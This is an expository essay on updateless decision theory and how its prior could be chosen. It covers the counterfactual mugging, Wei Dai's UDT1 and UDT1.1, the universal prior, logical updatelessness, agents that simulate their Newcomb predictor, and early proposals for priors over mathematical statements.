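# Choosing the prior for updateless decision theory from a theory of reasoning

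## Why updateless decision theory depends on its prior

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai first described in August 2009 on the discussion forum LessWrong. Under most theories of choice, an agent acts on its current beliefs. A UDT agent instead acts on its prior, the beliefs it held before it had observed or worked out anything. It picks the plan that looked best according to that prior, then carries out the part that covers its present situation. Its choice of plan therefore depends on the prior, but UDT doesn't specify what the prior should be. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) treats that as a separate matter: the theory "can run on top of any prior", and people who work through toy problems give the agent a small prior made for the purpose.

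### Two rules of choice

A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before it takes in any evidence. Updating means revising probabilities after learning something, and the usual rule for it is conditionalization. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow states the rule as follows: someone whose experience makes them certain of *e*, and of nothing stronger, should move to their prior credences conditional on *e*. For example, a person who gives each face of a die a one in six chance, and then learns that the roll was even, rules out the odd faces and gives each even face a one in three chance.

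Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the agent's standards. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent might face.

Let w stand for a possible world, meaning one complete way things might go, and let P(w) be its prior probability. An updateful agent, which chooses by its current probabilities, observes o and then picks the action a that maximises

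Σ_w P(w | o) × U(w, a).

An agent that follows UDT picks the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) × U(w, π),

and on observing o it does what π prescribes for o. The observation still matters to this agent, because it settles which line of the policy applies. It never changes the weights P(w). An early explainer by the LessWrong user AlephNeil, *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), reduces the theory to this one change: the agent stops conditioning on its data and maximises unconditional expected utility.

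Whether a decision theory is updateless is independent of a better-known dispute about how an agent should work out what follows from an act. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) distinguishes evidential, causal and functional ways of doing that and gives each an updateful and an updateless version, making six theories. The three updateless theories depend on a prior in the sense discussed here.

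For most everyday decisions the two rules agree, and a line of algebra explains why. Group the worlds by what the agent observes in them, and the quantity that UDT maximises becomes

Σ_o P(o) × Σ_w P(w | o) × U(w, π).

Suppose that in the worlds where the agent sees o, its payoff depends only on what it does on seeing o. Each inner sum then involves a single action, so the agent can maximise the total by maximising each inner sum separately. The factor P(o) is constant, so it doesn't affect which action is best. The best policy therefore consists of the actions an updateful agent would choose. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) states more generally that an agent using UDT behaves as if it had updated whenever its choice on one branch has a negligible effect on the value and the probability of the others. Updateless and updateful agents choose different actions only when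 something that happens in one possible world depends on what the agent does in another. Abram Demski elsewhere calls such a dependence a cross-branch entanglement.

### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example is *Counterfactual Mugging*, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posted in March 2009. Omega, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. You will get nothing in return and will never meet Omega again. But Omega explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have paid you $10,000 if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails.

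| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value by the prior | Value once you have seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If utility is proportional to money, the expected value of paying under the prior is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After seeing the coin land tails, an updateful agent gives heads probability zero, so it values paying at −$100 and refuses. An agent that follows UDT pays because it still gives the heads world its prior weight of one half.

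An updateful agent that heard of the offer before the toss would see the same expected gain of $4,950, and would want to commit itself to paying. Nesov suggests a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if Omega asks and you refuse. In his puzzle you have no chance to sign one, because you first hear of the game after the coin has landed. The agent would thus prefer to pay before the toss and to refuse after it, even though it had allowed for the coin landing this way. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. A dynamically consistent agent still wants, when the time comes, to do what it would have planned for that moment. The Alignment Forum's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* records that the two most common theories, causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, are both dynamically inconsistent on this puzzle, because an agent following either would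 agree to pay if asked in advance but refuses when the request arrives.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an equivalent card game that doesn't need a fantastical figure like Omega. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob's payoff rewards him for stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons. If Alice draws a Low card and shows it, p is zero and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of player who shows Low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High, and she will lose a whole dollar whenever she draws High. Showing Low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average. Never showing a card leaves Bob at one half and costs her 25 cents every time. To follow this better policy, Alice has to accept an avoidable loss when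 she holds a Low card, in order to reduce what she would have lost had she drawn High.

An agent that follows UDT needs no contract to do this, since it uses the same weights after the deal as before. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch a proof of the stronger claim that an agent that selects its whole policy by UDT never strictly prefers a policy on which it modifies itself, provided that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. This is an advantage over the updateful theories, but every expectation in the proof is taken under the agent's own prior, so the argument holds just as well if that prior is unreasonable.

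### What evidence can and cannot repair

The LessWrong post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (July 2009) contains a question for everyone who had agreed to pay: "where did the 0.5s come from in your calculation?" The immediate answer is that Omega called the coin fair, but without that stipulation the verdict can change. If the prior gives heads probability q, paying is worth 10,000q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only when q exceeds 1/101, about 1%. Two agents who both follow UDT and see the same coin land tails can therefore disagree about paying if one began with q = 0.5 and the other with q = 0.001. Demski makes the same point in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018). The gains from paying go to other possible selves that the paying agent no longer believes in, and the claim that paying has the higher expected value "depends entirely on one's prior".

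Updateful agents also have priors, but evidence gradually reduces the influence of a poor one. Demski and Garrabrant give a bound for predictions scored by the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule will fall short of any hypothesis h in its prior by at most log(1/P(h)) in total, over any number of observations. If the prior gave the best hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, the shortfall is at most about ten bits, which is what a forecaster would lose by giving even odds on ten events that the hypothesis predicted with certainty. This guarantee covers predictions, and the known optimality results for actions also assume that the prior gives the true environment some weight.

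A variant of the mugging in *Understanding Trust* shows that whether an updateless agent gets the same protection depends on how the branches are linked. In this variant, Omega asks for $10 on heads, against a possible $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias initially equally likely, and Omega first lets you watch some demonstration tosses. Suppose ten tosses all come up heads. By the usual calculation, the chance of heads on the next toss is now 11/12, but paying is a good bet only if that chance is below 10/11.

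In one version, if the coin lands tails, Omega asks what you would have done after seeing the tosses you actually saw. An agent following UDT then refuses to pay, just as if it had updated. In the other version, Omega pays out on tails with a probability equal to your total chance of paying, summed over all the demonstrations you might have seen. The same agent now pays, even after a thousand heads in a row, because the coin was fair on average under its prior and it keeps deciding by that average whatever tosses it sees.

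An updateless agent ordinarily responds to evidence. But when its behaviour in this world affects how well it does in other worlds, it gives a hypothesis its original weight even after the evidence has refuted it. If that weight was a mistake, no observation will correct it.

A commenter on Demski's 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* doubted that UDT is special in this respect. The commenter's example was an ordinary Bayesian who starts with a high probability that God will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eats them. The example is fair, but no earthly evidence bears on that hypothesis, whereas an updateless agent can keep acting on hypotheses that its evidence has flatly contradicted. The commenter also asked why a "good" or "reasonable" prior would not solve the problem. It might, but someone would still have to specify which priors are reasonable.

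### Proofs as well as observations

So far the agent has learned by looking, but it can also learn by thinking. Textbook probability theory cannot represent this, because it assumes that a probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Demski and Garrabrant, following common usage, call this assumption logical omniscience. No real reasoner is logically omniscient. Someone who knows how to define pi may not know whether its trillionth digit is odd or even, and may reasonably bet at even odds. Logical uncertainty is this kind of uncertainty, about statements whose truth mathematics settles but which the agent has not worked out.

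In the counterlogical mugging, Omega bases its offer on a digit of pi instead of a coin toss. Calculating the digit changes the agent's probabilities just as seeing the coin does, and Omega can exploit either change equally easily. An agent that ignores what it has seen but acts on what it has proved will refuse to pay, although it would have promised to pay before doing the calculation. To be fully dynamically consistent, the agent has to choose by the probabilities it had before it observed or computed anything. Choosing by the probabilities it had before any computation is called logical updatelessness.

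This makes the prior much harder to supply. An agent that sets aside its observations can still work out what each policy would bring about in each world, but if it sets aside its calculations as well, it risks discarding that reasoning. In the discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski considers a mugging that depends on whether some large number is prime. The agent should be ignorant enough to treat the question as open and pay Omega, but not so ignorant that it fails to understand the structure of the offer and acts randomly. Demski sees no natural place to draw the line on how many rules of thumb for spotting primes the agent should use. According to Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, a reasoner that has not yet had time to think can believe almost anything about mathematics, so its "prior" is "terrible" and policies chosen using it will be more or less arbitrary.

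The agent's beliefs about itself raise a second difficulty. To compare policies, the agent needs to know what would follow from each of them, including those it will not adopt. But which policy a program adopts is a logical fact, so a logically omniscient agent that knew its own source code would give probability 0 to every policy except its own. An expected utility conditional on a probability-0 event is 0/0, which is undefined. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein raised this problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). They thought a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty might help, but observed that no satisfactory one existed then. The prior therefore has to assign sensible probabilities both to mathematical statements and to what would happen if the agent did things that it logically does not do.

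### The question of a source

The description of a puzzle includes the prior, such as a probability of one half for each of two worlds. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asks, "How did the agent get the correct prior?" Taken literally, the puzzle describes an agent that comes into existence with these probabilities and immediately meets Omega. A more realistic agent came into existence some time ago with no notion of Omega, learned a good deal about the world, and eventually gathered enough evidence to be confident that it faces this particular offer.

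The puzzle does not state the prior outright. Omega tells you that the coin has landed tails, so to apply UDT you have to reconstruct a state of mind in which heads was still as likely as tails. Demski says that extrapolating a usable prior from a described situation is extremely important, and that the main point of his essay could be put in those terms.

A principled prior would come from a general account of how a good reasoner assigns probabilities before seeing the evidence. The account would not mention Omega or coins, and the probability of one half would follow from it. The best-known proposal of this kind for empirical matters is Solomonoff's universal prior, which treats computer programs as hypotheses and gives more weight to shorter ones. For UDT, the account would also have to cover mathematics, the consequences of the agent's own policies, and situations that nobody had listed.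 Demski and Garrabrant note that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, but an agent smaller than its world will sometimes have to think of possibilities that were not in its prior.

One can reply that no such account is needed, because priors are subjective and an agent has nothing better to trust than its own. Demski imagines someone making this reply and answers that a consistent subjectivist should not call Omega's coin fair, since the coin lands one way or the other and even odds describe somebody's ignorance. Nesov had already added a postscript to the original puzzle that makes the coin deterministic, so the agent never had a real chance of getting the $10,000.

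Accuracy, the usual standard for judging beliefs, cannot select the prior either. The most accurate prior for that coin would have given tails probability 1, and an updateless agent with that prior refuses to pay, just as an updateful agent does. Anyone who thinks the agent should pay has to explain why the prior should give tails probability one half when the coin was always going to land tails.

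## The first formulations, 2009 to 2013

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai wrote the first version of UDT as the specification of a computer program. He asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, can read its own source code. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai specifies how S should get from X to Y, but leaves the designer to supply the prior, which consists of two sets of numbers.

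### Dai's algorithm

Dai begins by considering what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output. Any program that calls S with that input would receive Y, and someone who knew the program could trace the difference through the rest of its run. The choice also affects programs that never call S but run other code that always gives the same output as S. Dai calls these effects logical consequences. They explain how the choice can affect a predictor such as Omega without physically influencing it, since a good enough model of the agent performs the same calculation as the agent.

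The physical universe, in this scheme, is one more program with S running somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which program that is, so its designer gives it a list of candidates, P1, P2, P3 and so on. An execution history is a record of everything that one program does when it runs. The designer also supplies a utility function U, which scores each combination of histories E = ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, with one history for each program. On receiving X, the agent does the following:

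1. For each possible output Y, it estimates how probable each combination E would be if S returned Y on input X.
2. It multiplies each of these probabilities by U(E) and adds up the results, which gives the expected utility of Y.
3. It returns the output with the highest expected utility.

McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal restatement, writes the quantity in the second step as

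EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E).

M is the "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that forms beliefs about what the programs would do. The agent needs it because it may have the source code of every program on the list but lack the time to run them. Dai calls handling this mathematical uncertainty an open problem and assumes that the subroutine exists. He also regards maximising expected utility under such uncertainty as a placeholder until someone solves the problem.

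The formula has no separate term for the prior weight of a world, because Dai puts those weights inside U. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, U splits into a weighted sum Σ_i p_i × u_i(E_i), where p_i is the weight of program P_i and u_i scores that program's histories. The expected utility becomes

EU_X(Y) = Σ_i p_i × Σ_{E_i} M_i(X, Y, E_i) × u_i(E_i),

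where M_i gives the probabilities for the histories of P_i alone. The weights p_i deal with the agent's uncertainty about which program is its universe. M deals with its uncertainty about what a given program does.

Dai's treatment of the counterfactual mugging uses both. In his program the agent starts with $100, and Omega asks for the money if the coin lands heads, rather than tails as in Nesov's original. Dai writes the two weights of 0.5 directly into the agent's goal. The agent relies on M to judge whether Omega will predict that it pays, because the prediction is the output of a function whose code the agent has to examine. Suppose that, according to M, choosing to pay raises the probability of a favourable prediction by d. Paying then gains 0.5 × $10,000 × d and costs 0.5 × $100, so the agent pays if d is greater than 1%. An agent that thought Omega was guessing would set d at zero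 and keep its money, even with the right weights on the coin.

Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. The agent predicts the colour of each ball as it is drawn and scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual colour. It never updates, yet after one red ball its best output for red is 4/9, the same as a Bayesian's. This is because Dai's program considers all 10! orders in which the balls could be drawn and weights them equally. With other weights, the same algorithm would return a different number.

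For an agent meant to cope with anything, Dai suggests extending the list to every mathematical structure, following the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all such structures exist physically. A designer could no longer fit the weights or the intuition to a particular puzzle, and Dai acknowledges that the open problems would need solutions in their most general form.

### Choosing a whole policy

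This first version, now known as UDT1, picks one output at a time. Dai had assumed that this would lead the agent to the best overall policy, but in February 2010 he offered an apparent counterexample. Two copies of the agent receive different inputs, 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. Each copy gets $10 if the answers differ and nothing if they match. The copy that receives 1 needs to know what the second copy would answer if the first answered A. But the second copy has the same problem in reverse, and Dai could find nothing in UDT1 that would break the symmetry.

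His revised version, UDT1.1, puts the input aside at first. The agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs, which is to say every policy, and computes

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E).

The agent finds the best mapping before it looks at its input, then returns the output that the mapping gives for that input. The game with two copies has four mappings, and the two that produce different answers tie for the best. If both copies break ties by the same rule, such as alphabetical order, they choose the same mapping, which gives each copy a different answer.

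UDT1.1 therefore has M estimate the effects of whole policies instead of single outputs, but the source of M's probabilities is still unspecified. McAllister's version requires only that M's values are never negative and add up to 1 for each mapping. A designer could meet these conditions with an intuition on which Omega's prediction depends on the agent's policy, or with one on which the prediction is the same whatever the agent does. An agent with the first intuition would pay Omega and an agent with the second would refuse, and both would be applying UDT1.1 correctly. McAllister points out that Dai doesn't explain how the intuition works, or even how much of the programs' source code it has access to.

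### Probabilities as degrees of caring

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four views of what the weights on worlds measure. On the ordinary view, only one possible world is real, and a probability expresses a belief about which one it is. On the second, all possible worlds are real, and probabilities express beliefs about which of them one is in. On the third, some worlds are more real than others, and probabilities measure how real each one is. Dai leans towards the fourth, on which all possible worlds are real and the probability of a world represents how much the agent cares about it.

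Dai's reason is that every prior looks arbitrary. A prior is meant to represent total ignorance, yet anyone who inspected a particular prior could extract some information from it, and an agent that has observed nothing could not have acquired that information. Dai considers the reply that evolution built useful expectations into our genes, but answers that this only moves the problem back. If inherited expectations are trustworthy, it is because evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating, which would have needed a prior too. Arbitrariness is hard to defend in beliefs, but people are generally allowed to have arbitrary values.

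An agent's choices could not refute this view, because UDT only ever multiplies a world's weight by the utilities of the outcomes there. If a designer doubled one world's weight and halved all the utilities in it, each policy's weighted total would stay the same. The agent's behaviour therefore can't show whether it thinks a world is likely or cares about it a great deal.

If the weights are values, no prior over worlds is the correct one. An agent that gives heads a weight of one in a thousand and refuses to pay Omega cares little about what happens in heads worlds, but it has made no mistake about the coin. Deriving its weights from a theory of good reasoning would be like deriving someone's taste in music from logic. Dai admits a drawback of this view, which is that it adds another hard problem to those already classed as problems about values, where it may never be solved.

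A commenter on the post thought this allowed wishful thinking, since if no fact makes one set of weights right, an agent could put all the weight on worlds where everything turns out well. The commenter had previously favoured simple hypotheses because they had worked, but that justification assumes that one particular world is real. The reply in the thread was that people already care about what happens in less convenient worlds, and would not put all their money into lottery tickets if told that every possible world exists. Switching to more pleasant weights would be like rewriting one's utility function to give every outcome infinite value. This explains well enough why an agent with settled weights would keep them, but it doesn't help a designer who has yet to choose any.

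The caring view also fits only half of the prior. The agent may get to decide how much it cares about a program, but it doesn't decide in the same way what the program does when it runs, and M can be wrong about that.

### The universal prior

Anyone who would rather have a principle than a preference has an obvious candidate in Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose that such a machine, U, reads its program from a tape of random bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1. The universal prior of a string x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x:

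P_U(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|).

The sum covers every program p that makes U print x, and |p| is the number of bits U has read by then. A 10-bit program contributes 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about a millionth. The definition doesn't refer to any particular subject matter, and it gives some weight to every world that a program can generate. By Demski and Garrabrant's bound, an agent that updates from this prior loses at most k bits of accuracy to a k-bit program. In Dai's scheme, this corresponds to setting each weight p_i according to the length of P_i.

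Dai objects that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. Programs that are short on one machine may be long on another, so the prior contains information about which machine was chosen, and he asks where that information came from. The usual answer is that universal machines can imitate one another. If machine V needs c extra bits to imitate U, then V's prior gives every string at least 2^(−c) times the probability that U's prior gives it. An agent that updates therefore loses at most c bits of predictive accuracy over its whole life by using V instead of U.

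An agent that follows UDT can't count on the difference shrinking as it learns more. In the counterfactual mugging, paying is worthwhile as long as the heads world has more than a hundredth of the weight of the tails world. If the two worlds started with equal weights, and a change of machine made the program for the heads world seven bits longer relative to the other, the relative weight of the heads world would fall by a factor of 128 and the agent would refuse to pay. Such a machine would be an odd choice for describing a coin, since the two outcomes seem equally easy to specify. But a seven-bit gap is not unusual between two quite different accounts of how the world works. The choice of machine also affects whether different agents could share a prior.

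The universal prior is also uncomputable. Computing P_U(x) exactly requires knowing which programs ever print x, and no general method can determine that for every program. Running more programs for longer gives increasing lower bounds on P_U(x), but doesn't reveal how far they are from the exact value. An agent that adopted the universal prior would therefore be uncertain what its own prior was. To act, it would have to estimate a mathematical quantity, and in Dai's design M produces estimates of that kind.

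The universal prior is no help to M, because it assigns weights to programs as if what each one does were already known. In one program, for example, Omega calculates the millionth digit of pi and makes an offer that depends on whether the digit is odd or even. That program has only one possible history for a given policy of the agent. Omega might misread the digit in another program, but the digit itself is the same in every program. The universal prior therefore contains nothing that corresponds to the even odds that someone who hasn't done the calculation would give to odd and even.

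### A mathematical coin

UDT1 and UDT1.1 set aside what the agent has observed but not what it has worked out, because M can use the results of every calculation it has had time to finish. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, argues that this leaves a gap.

The post grew out of a bargaining problem of Dai's. One agent wants the universe to contain as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as many staples as possible. Omega uses a digit of pi to decide which of them gets control. The winner can make either 10^10 of the things it wants or 10^20 of the things its rival wants. Before either agent knows the digit, both would gain from a pact that the winner will make what its rival wants. Once the winner has calculated the digit, it can see that a world in which its rival won is mathematically impossible. The problem is whether it should still honour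 the pact.

The counterlogical mugging reduces this to a choice for one agent. In the post's version, the millionth digit of pi replaces the coin. An odd digit counts as heads, and Omega asks for the $100 if the digit is even. By the time Omega makes the offer, the agent has enough computing power to check the digit, so the request looks to it more like a demand for $100 because 2 + 2 = 4.

The argument for paying considers an AI that has to write a successor. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the AI will receive whatever the successor wins or loses. The only feature of the successor that matters here is whether it pays when Omega asks. Choosing that feature amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI gives each parity a probability of one half, it will accept the bet and write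 a successor that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. An AI that would itself refuse in that position has a reason to replace itself with a program that reasons differently.

The post concludes that an agent that can bet on digits of pi and doesn't want to rewrite itself seems to need an unchanging "logical prior" over mathematical statements. The agent's designer would set the weights once, as "logical degrees of caring", and the agent would keep them no matter how obvious the facts later became. The post calls this conclusion startling and asks whether it can be avoided.

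Commenters proposed several solutions. One argued that an observation only locates a UDT agent within a fixed collection of worlds, while a proof changes the agent's view of the collection itself, and so of how good each policy was all along. The agent then has two assessments of the same policy, one from before the proof and one from after it, and UDT's original rationale doesn't favour the earlier one. This commenter was inclined not to pay. Another was suspicious of Omega. The outcome of a physical coin toss doesn't depend on Omega's intentions, but someone who picks a digit of pi may already know its value, so the agent would need a theory of how Omega chose that digit.

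We can easily remove the suspicion about Omega by stipulating that the rule about the millionth digit is part of how the world works. The point about proofs is more serious, but it doesn't affect the argument from the successor, which concerns only what the AI would want to build. A later comment separated the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of which decision theory to follow oneself. A logical prior is very likely the right answer to the first. Dai was asking the second, which is much harder to settle for a reasoner who already knows the digit.

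### The agent that simulates its predictor

The counterlogical mugging requires Omega to stake money on a digit. The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a second problem that produces a similar loss without a bet. It is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agents that reliably take only the closed box leave with $1,000,000.

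If the agent has much more computing power than the predictor, it can work out the predictor's calculation and learn what the prediction was. M then returns the same prediction for every policy, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the closed box contains. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent step by step, but it can follow this reasoning in outline. It concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed box empty. The agent gets $1,000 and would have done better with less computing power.

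The predictor left the box empty because of how the agent reasons, so the prediction depends on the agent even though the agent can calculate it. The same predictor could have filled the box if it had known that the agent would ignore the prediction it calculated.

Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal model of the problem in 2011, and *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) works through it alongside a case in which the agent succeeds. Both cases use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, a standard set theory strong enough to prove that PA is sound, meaning that PA proves only truths. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then for one that leads to $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first action for which it finds such a proof. The predictor fills the closed box only if it finds a proof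 that the agent will take one box.

In the successful case, the predictor searches the proofs of PA, and the agent searches the proofs of ZFC up to some large length N. The agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does. It therefore finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and no proof that either action leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the box is full.

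The other case swaps the two systems. The agent searches PA without limit, and the predictor searches ZFC up to length N. Because the predictor's search is finite, PA can reproduce it and prove its result. If the predictor fills the closed box, the agent finds a proof that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent finds a proof that taking both yields $1,000 and no proof of anything better. The agent takes both boxes either way. The predictor finds a short proof of this and leaves the closed box empty.

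One commenter on the model notes that PA can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so an agent limited to PA arguably has reason to distrust the prediction. On that view, taking both boxes isn't a mistake. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would yield $0 and doesn't prove that it would yield $1,000,000.

An agent that chose using the beliefs it held before the calculation would avoid the loss. Suppose those beliefs gave a probability r that the prediction would match its policy, whichever policy it adopted. Taking one box would then be worth $1,000,000 × r, and taking both would be worth $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − r). Taking one box is better whenever r exceeds 0.5005, so the agent would only need to expect the predictor to do slightly better than chance. The agent could still calculate the prediction, provided it didn't let the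 answer change its choice.

### Giving weight to impossible worlds

In both problems, the agent does well only if it gives weight to a world that its own mathematics rules out. In the mugging, this is a world where an even digit is odd, and in Newcomb's problem, it is one where the predictor's program returns an output that it doesn't actually return. A prior that covered such cases would have to give weight to impossible worlds as well as possible ones.

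Such a prior would have to give up the logical omniscience that ordinary probability theory assumes. In the impossible worlds, the axioms would have to hold while some of their consequences failed.

It is also hard to say what else would be true in them. Suppose the digit is odd. To decide whether to hand over the $10,000, Omega needs to know what the agent would have done after verifying that the digit was even. One commenter on the 2012 post argued that the problem isn't well defined, because a sound check of an odd digit never shows that it is even. Ordinary logic doesn't help, since a false premise implies everything, so "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true.

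Another commenter suggested that Omega should go by whichever of the two statements has the shorter proof. If the agent's code plainly says to pay, a few lines are enough to prove that it pays on an even digit. To prove that it refuses, one would first have to refute the premise by calculating a million digits of pi. The post's author welcomed the idea, but it soon ran into a difficulty. Some digits might have a very short calculation, and it seems unfair for Omega to penalise the agent for that. A possible answer is that a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to settle than the agent's own behaviour. Even if that is right, the rule gives no probabilities. Omega can use it to interpret a supposition, but the agent still has to decide how much weight to give the impossible world.

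The caring view doesn't carry over easily to the mathematical version either. In the ordinary mugging, someone who believes that all possible worlds are real can say that the $100 buys $10,000 for a copy of the agent in another world. The mathematical version has no such copy, because no mathematical structure contains a different millionth digit of pi. One commenter called caring about mathematical statements a type error, though an agent might care about the structures they describe.

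Later theories in the same family had the same difficulty. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, requires an agent to consider what would happen if the mathematical function behind its decision had a different output. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to compute the probability of an outcome under such an impossible supposition. The 2012 post offered no method for this either, and ended with the question of what a formal logical prior could look like.

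## Priors over mathematical statements, 2012 to 2018

The "logical prior" that the 2012 post asked for would assign probabilities to mathematical sentences before the agent had proved any of them. The ordinary laws of probability don't allow this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains why, using as an example the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Under these laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Any statement implies every truth of arithmetic, so if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies the claim. A reasoner that obeys the laws must then be as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives the claim probability 0.

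Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, reaches the same conclusion through models, the mathematical structures in which a set of axioms holds. A coherent assignment of probabilities, meaning one that obeys the usual laws, corresponds to a probability distribution over models of the axioms. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is true in a model drawn from that distribution. A theorem is true in every model, so it has probability 1. The reasoner can therefore be unsure only about sentences that the axioms don't settle, and the axioms settle every digit of pi.

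People make sensible guesses about mathematical statements they haven't checked. In Yuan's example, someone who hasn't yet tried dividing a large number N by anything can give it a chance of about 1/ln N of being prime, which is about one in 230 for a number near 10^100.

The obvious remedy is to apply the law about implications only after the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues attribute versions of this idea to the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967 and the computer scientist Paul Christiano in 2014, but point out that it doesn't determine the probabilities before the reasoner finds a proof. At that stage, they say, a good reasoner would give about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7, and would avoid extreme confidence without a proof. If it saw that two claims couldn't both be true, it would give them probabilities adding up to at most 1, even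 if it couldn't settle either claim.

### Drawing a theory at random

Abram Demski proposed a prior over sentences in 2012. Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, first considers adapting the universal prior by numbering all sentences and letting the nth bit of a string record whether the nth sentence is true. The trouble is that the universal prior treats the bits as mere bits. After accepting A, it would still leave some probability for "not A". Demski's own construction builds the logic into the sampling:

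1. Draw a sentence at random from a simple grammar that makes short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with those already kept, and otherwise throw it away.
3. Repeat for ever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ever joins the collection. The process eventually draws every theorem, and it never rejects one because a theorem can't contradict a consistent collection. Every theorem therefore has probability 1, and every contradiction has probability 0. If logic neither proves nor refutes a sentence A, whether A joins depends on whether the process first keeps something that implies A or something that rules it out.

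The finished prior is thus as logically omniscient as any other coherent one. But no program can carry out the second step exactly, because no general method exists for deciding whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski's approximation searches for a contradiction for a limited time t after each draw and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. Each run stops when it reaches a given sentence A or "not A", and the next run uses a larger t. The share of runs that end in A approaches A's true prior probability.

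Uncertainty about theorems appears only in these unfinished approximations. If a theorem's proof takes longer than t to find, the approximation treats the theorem like any other open sentence. An agent using such an approximation as its UDT prior would have to choose t, and nothing in the construction favours one value over another. Demski later met the same difficulty in deciding how much an agent should know about primes.

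### Learning general laws

Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, list properties that a prior should have and ask whether any prior has them all. One property is that evidence should be able to confirm general laws. As a reasoner verifies more and more instances of "every number has property F", its probability for the law should approach 1.

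Hutter and colleagues obtain this from two conditions. The Gaifman condition, named after the logician Haim Gaifman, requires the probability of a general law to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true. The Cournot condition requires positive probabilities for sentences that might be true, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability from zero. The strongest form of the Cournot condition, which covers every sentence with a model, contradicts the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues prove that there are priors satisfying both the Gaifman condition and a weaker form of the Cournot condition.

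Demski acknowledges that his prior lacks this property, since seeing instances of a law doesn't push its probability to 1. But his prior has a computable approximation, and Garrabrant and colleagues report that Hutter's does not. According to *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that these two advantages conflict. Under some plausible further assumptions, a computable prior whose probabilities go to 1 for true laws of the form "every number passes this check" will give low probability to true statements of a more complex form, "for every number there is another such that…". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the first form. The twin prime conjecture has the second, because it says that beyond every number there is another pair of primes that differ by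 2.

Demski's prior also has trouble with statistics. A MIRI workshop in December 2013 drew up four requirements for a logical prior, which Hahn, in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, records:

- A computer should be able to calculate the prior and quickly approximate the effect of a new axiom.
- As the reasoner considers more sentences, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that doesn't depend on the order in which it adds them.
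- A sentence of length n that logic doesn't exclude should have a probability of at least 2^(−n).
- If the reasoner learns that 90% of a long list of otherwise unrelated sentences are true, it should give each of them a probability of about 0.9.

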